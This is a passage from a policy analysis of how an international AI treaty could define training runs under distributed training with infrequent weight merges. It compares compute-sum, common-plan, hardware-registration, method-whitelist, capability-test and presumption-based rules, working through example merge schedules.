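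Article X also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. A majority of the treaty's council must approve each one, the host government must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year unless the council changes the limit. The interval between merges matters only once inspectors arrive. In a one-day visit they would see many merges under Schedule A, but probably none under Schedule B. If they saw none, they would have to reconstruct the schedule from the site's checkpoints and logs, without the advance commitments that make the records of declared training easier to trust.

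## Definitions that do not depend on frequency

Inspectors have to reconstruct the merge schedule only because a frequency cutoff makes the number of runs depend on it. Negotiators could instead base the rule on the compute behind a model, the developer's plans, the chips, the training methods or the finished model's abilities. Each choice changes what inspectors must prove and which lawful projects the treaty would restrict.

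### Adding up the compute behind a model

The most direct rule would be: "A model's compute is the sum of all training that contributed to its weights, with each operation counted once. No one may create a model whose compute exceeds the limit." This is close to how the EU treats merged weights, except that the EU imposes a set of duties and this rule would impose a ban.

The four workers in the standing example together use 0.04e24 FLOP a day, so they pass 1e24 FLOP on day 25. Under Schedule A, the developer breaks the rule at the next merge, at most 69 minutes later. Under Schedule B, the developer breaks it on day 30, when training the merged weights has used 1.2e24 FLOP, and under Schedule C, on day 90. The developer breaks the rule under all three schedules, and the merge interval only changes the date.

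The words "counted once" prevent the rule from counting a shared starting model twice. For two models,

merged total = total of model 1 + total of model 2 − compute they share.

Suppose two people fine-tune the same public model, which took 0.9e24 FLOP to train, and each uses another 1e20 FLOP. Adding their totals gives about 1.8e24 FLOP, well over the limit. Counting the shared training only once gives 0.9002e24 FLOP, which is under the limit, so anyone may average the two versions.

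With more than two models, the developer would list every separate stretch of training in the models' history and count each stretch once. In the version of Schedule C that begins with nine days of joint training, each copy ends with 1.17e24 FLOP, of which 0.36e24 comes from the joint period and 0.81e24 from its own training. Adding the four copies gives 4.68e24, but the correct total is 3.6e24 because the joint period should be counted only once. Each copy also exceeds the limit by itself, so this version breaks the rule even if nobody merges the copies.

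People who merge openly released models would need to know each model's total training compute and how much of it the models share. If the treaty required publishers to state both, a student could check a merge with simple arithmetic. As under a cutoff of "any merge at all", the sum would have to exclude compute from before the treaty. New training on an old model could still count towards the MIRI draft's limit of 1e23 FLOP. Two versions with 0.6e23 FLOP of new training each would be lawful separately, but averaging them would be unlawful because their combined new training is 1.2e23 FLOP.

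Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as contributing. For ordinary general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To assess whether a model has systemic risk, it also counts compute used for work such as generating private synthetic data. Inspectors could check the narrower measure more easily. The broader one would probably include more of the compute used in codistillation, because each worker would have to count what it used to run the other workers' copies.

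The rule's main weakness is that it takes effect late. Under Schedule C, nobody breaks it until the merge on day 90. The Commission's guidelines, under which providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to a model's capabilities, suggest a partial solution. If a treaty used the same words, four workers whose models the developer intended to merge would count together from the first day, but inspectors would need a way to establish that intent. Inspectors could also approve each worker on the condition that nobody merges its weights into a model above the limit, and keep the final weights to help them recognise a forbidden merge later.

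### Common plans and common control

A second rule would address intention directly: "Sub-runs that train copies of one model belong to the same run if one organisation controls them all, or if their operators plan to combine the results." Schedules A, B and C would each count as one run of 3.6e24 FLOP from the start, so inspectors could refuse approval before training began.

The rule has to refer to copies of one model, because otherwise a company that trained four unrelated models with 0.9e24 FLOP each would exceed the limit. Even then, a definition based on common control covers too much, because ten copies trained to compare settings, at 1.2e23 FLOP each, would count as 1.2e24 FLOP although the developer plans to keep only one. Negotiators could avoid this by relying on the developer's plan alone.

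A plan is difficult to prove, and sometimes there may not be one. A developer could train four copies, ostensibly to compare them, and decide on day 90 to average them. Until then, there would be no decision for documents or employees to reveal.

Inspectors could instead look for signs that a developer plans to merge the copies. Such a developer normally divides the data among the copies and keeps their settings the same, whereas a developer comparing settings varies them and gives every copy the same data. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would see both the data and the code before they approved a run. The four workers in the standing example have the same starting weights and settings but train on different quarters of 15 trillion tokens, and there are few reasons to use 3.6e24 FLOP this way other than to merge the results. Inspectors could still be wrong to infer a plan to merge, since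 some researchers train copies on different data to study what the data contributes.

Staff can also provide evidence. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers who report planned violations and void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports. These protections suit a rule about plans better than one about merge intervals, because an employee may know that the copies are meant for one model without knowing how often they synchronize.

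A definition based on control or on a plan does not cover a student who averages two companies' published models, because the student controlled neither sub-run and the companies never agreed to combine them. A rule that adds up compute would cover this case by prohibiting the student's merge.

According to Kryś and colleagues, most decentralised training networks still have some kind of centre, either a server that merges the model or an organisation that coordinates the participants. A government could hold the operator of that centre responsible for the training. In a true peer-to-peer network, however, participants could join without anyone's approval. They would share a plan, in that all had joined to train a common model, but each might contribute very little and none could stop the others.

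The MIRI draft prohibits governments from funding, hosting, supervising or otherwise assisting banned research. Scher and colleagues explain that this keeps each state responsible when the work is split among several jurisdictions. A similar prohibition on assisting an oversized training run would make each participant's contribution unlawful, even if nobody was responsible for the whole.

### Registering the hardware

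Negotiators could also regulate chips instead of runs, with a rule such as "Every cluster of AI chips above a stated size must be registered, and unregistered chips may not train a model together." Schedules A, B and C all comply if the four workers are registered. Otherwise, all three violate the rule on the first day, before any merge.

The MIRI draft already contains much of this. Governments would have to update their register of covered clusters at least every 90 days, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. But Rahman (2026) found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that limits on cluster size alone do not prevent large distributed training runs. Rahman, who works at MIRI, proposes several additions to the draft.

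The first is the memory limit that MIRI has already added to its definition of a cluster. The original definition measured only how fast a cluster could calculate, whereas memory restricts how large a model it can hold. Rahman estimates that the new limit would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 1e25 FLOP by roughly half. In an earlier summary of his work, MIRI said the cost would nearly double. Both estimate that training a model of the same quality would take about five times as many sites. Research workstations with four to eight chips would remain exempt, so Rahman considers the burden on lawful users low.

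Rahman also argues for a registry of individual chips that records who owns them, when they change hands and when they go out of use. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of all such chips and sales but left it out, partly because they expected few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had catalogued the clusters. Rahman favors a registry because distributed training wastes some of its compute and so needs more chips in total than a single cluster would, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would make those extra chips harder to obtain unnoticed.

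Future chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a coded message and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. If many chips stopped answering, inspectors would know something was wrong. Existing chips do not have this feature, and it could not be added to most of them later, so this method could not confirm where those chips are for as long as they remained useful.

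Rahman argues for whistleblower programmes because many people are needed to buy, install and maintain the chips at each site, and any of them could report what they know. His model is the SEC's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training.

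He judges both a registry with location checks and whistleblower programmes to be highly effective against private groups. He rates the registry as medium against governments and the programmes as low, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. These ratings are his own judgements, but they suggest that both measures would be least effective against governments, which is where a treaty between rival states most needs them.

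Some critics doubt that hardware rules can work at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's argument that computing for AI is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over the world's distributed computing infrastructure. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale.

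Mueller's objection is weaker against a rule limited to AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the main processors for these chips, so governments could monitor new supply without controlling every computer. Kryś and colleagues add that the new training methods change how developers use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. The objection would hold if ordinary computers became good enough for large-scale training.

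Hardware registration has a more basic limitation for the four workers. Inspectors would know where all the chips were and what they were doing, but they would still need another rule to decide whether to count the workers' compute as a single total of 3.6e24 FLOP.

### Restricting the methods

The treaty could limit how developers train: "Training above 1e22 FLOP may use only approved methods, and averaging weights between separately trained workers is not an approved method." This would prohibit Schedules A and B. Schedule C would probably be lawful, because each worker trains by ordinary methods and the merge happens afterwards. To cover Schedule C, the rule would have to apply to merging as well as training.

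The MIRI draft has two restrictions of this kind. The first is a whitelist of approved methods. Runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only these methods, and inspectors must check the training code against the list. The draft's definition of methods includes "parallelism strategies", which covers ways of dividing training among groups of chips. A whitelist could therefore permit ordinary data-parallel training but not DiLoCo.

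The distinction between averaging gradients and averaging weights works badly as a definition of a run, but a whitelist can use it. If a treaty prohibited weight averaging instead of counting each worker as a separate run, developers would gain nothing by switching to it. Drawing the distinction badly would then inconvenience lawful developers but would not create a loophole.

The second restriction, in Article VIII, applies to research on distributed methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and on methods designed to evade the compute thresholds. The companion draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader and covers all distributed or decentralised training methods, as well as methods optimised for consumer hardware. Under both drafts, the treaty body would classify restricted research as either controlled research,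 which governments would have to monitor, or banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

Research restrictions would come too late to prevent basic DiLoCo, which has been public since 2023, but they could slow the development of better ways to merge rarely synchronized workers. If the efficiency factor e stayed low at long synchronization intervals, splitting a run would remain wasteful. However, a method's inventors often have other aims. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, was designed for reliability, but it also lets sites train with little contact. The qualifier in Article VIII would leave the treaty body to decide whether such a method mainly serves reliability or evasion.

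Many companies already have ordinary reasons to train at several sites. Kryś and colleagues report that the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI and Google spread the training of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for RAND by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), discusses distributed training as a way for Europe to combine its small and scattered supply of chips. It takes a long time to get power to any one European site, and governments find it hard to coordinate. Under laws like the EU AI Act, which permit large models if certain duties are met, a ban on these methods would be very costly.

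Under a ban at 1e24 FLOP, most of that burden disappears, because companies need several sites mainly for runs that the treaty would prohibit anyway. Even the running example, at 3.6 times the limit, needs only about 1,200 H100s, which one data centre can easily house. Developers whose data cannot move, such as the 200 hospitals in the earlier example, would lose most. The treaty body could exempt them or approve averaging for projects of that size. Each exception would need monitoring, but the treaty could still reasonably bar the method for runs close to the limit.

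### Testing the finished model

All the rules so far rely on indirect signs of what a model can do. A capability rule would measure its abilities directly: "No one may create, keep or run a model that scores above a stated level on the agreed tests." The rule would treat Schedules A, B and C the same if they produced equally capable models. If the one-time merge in Schedule C failed, the developer could keep the useless result. Negotiators would not need to define a run or estimate e.

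Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit of this kind, but they also want to prevent anyone from training a dangerous system at all, and testing a finished model comes too late for that. By then someone may have copied the weights. Testers can also miss abilities they did not think to look for.

Testing during training reduces this problem for some schedules. The MIRI draft lets the treaty body request checkpoints and order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities. Inspectors could test a merged model every 69 minutes under Schedule A, and on days 30 and 60 under Schedule B. Schedule C produces no merged model until the end, and testing a single worker would not reveal what the merge might add.

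Inspectors could make a trial merge themselves by averaging the four workers' checkpoints on an isolated machine on, say, day 20, when the combined compute was still 0.8e24 FLOP. If the average was clearly better than any single worker, they would know that the copies could be combined and that the final merge might be valuable. A poor average would be weaker evidence than a good one, because the developer might have a better merging method. The trial would also help under a common-plan rule, although it would show only that a merge was possible, not that the developer intended one.

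The EU AI Act already uses capability as its underlying test. *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on grounds such as its parameter count or dataset size. A treaty that froze progress could not use a comparison with the most advanced models, because those might be the models considered too dangerous to repeat. It would need a fixed level of capability, which negotiators would find harder to agree on than a number of FLOP.

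### Frequency as a presumption

In the EU, compute serves mainly to assign the burden of proof. A model that exceeds the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk until proven otherwise, which lawyers call a rebuttable presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider may contest this presumption. The Commission then accepts or rejects the provider's arguments.

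A treaty could use merge frequency in the same way and add up compute as a backstop:

"Inspectors shall treat workers that merge at least once per 1e22 FLOP as one run, unless the developer proves that the workers are not training a common model. No one may create a model whose total compute exceeds the limit, regardless of how often the workers merge."

Schedule A meets the frequency condition, so inspectors would treat it as one run of 3.6e24 FLOP and refuse approval before it began. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the workers shared one small component and otherwise remained separate models. Schedules B and C fall outside the presumption, and inspectors could approve their workers individually. But the developer could not carry out Schedule B's merge on day 30 or Schedule C's on day 90, because each merge would create a model above the limit.

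This removes most of the incentive to merge slightly less often than the cutoff. A developer that lengthened its interval from 10,400 steps to 10,401 would no longer gain permission to put 3.6e24 FLOP into one model. It would only delay when inspectors could intervene and put the burden of proof on them. Both effects would still help the developer, since inspectors would have to detect a later merge. A treaty might therefore need a second presumption for workers that merge rarely or not at all, based on signs of a common plan such as identical starting weights and divided data.

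A developer cannot prove that it will never merge four models, but it could hand the final weights to inspectors and delete all copies but one. Deletion would be weak evidence unless inspectors had controlled the storage throughout, because a hidden copy of a worker's weights would take up only 80 gigabytes. With that control, it would be strong evidence.

The table compares the five rules and the combination.

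| Rule | Coverage | Evidence needed | Lawful activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of compute behind the weights | A, B and C, once a merge exceeds the limit; also merges by third parties | Training history of every model in the merge | Some merges of large open models, including failed ones |
| Common plan or control | A, B and C from the first day; not unplanned merges by third parties | Ownership, plans, staff accounts, matching settings and divided data | Large comparisons of settings, if control alone is enough |
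| Hardware registration | A, B and C only if the workers are unregistered | Chip registry, inspections, whistleblowers | Registration duties for ordinary owners of large clusters |
| Approved methods only | A and B; C only if the rule also covers merging | Training code and checks that the developer followed it | Joint training on private data, training across several sites |
| Capability test | Any schedule whose model scores too high | Access to the model and reliable tests | Useful models above the permitted level |
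| Frequency presumption with compute sum | A from the first day; B and C once a merge exceeds the limit | Merge records for the presumption, training histories for the sum | Frequently merging projects that cannot rebut the presumption, and some merges of large open models |

Someone must also decide whether the developer has rebutted the presumption. In the EU, the Commission decides, subject to the courts. Under the MIRI draft, the four workers could not start if the American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about the evidence. Under the companion draft, silence counts as approval, so the presumption would have little effect unless the treaty also included a rule that silence does not rebut it.
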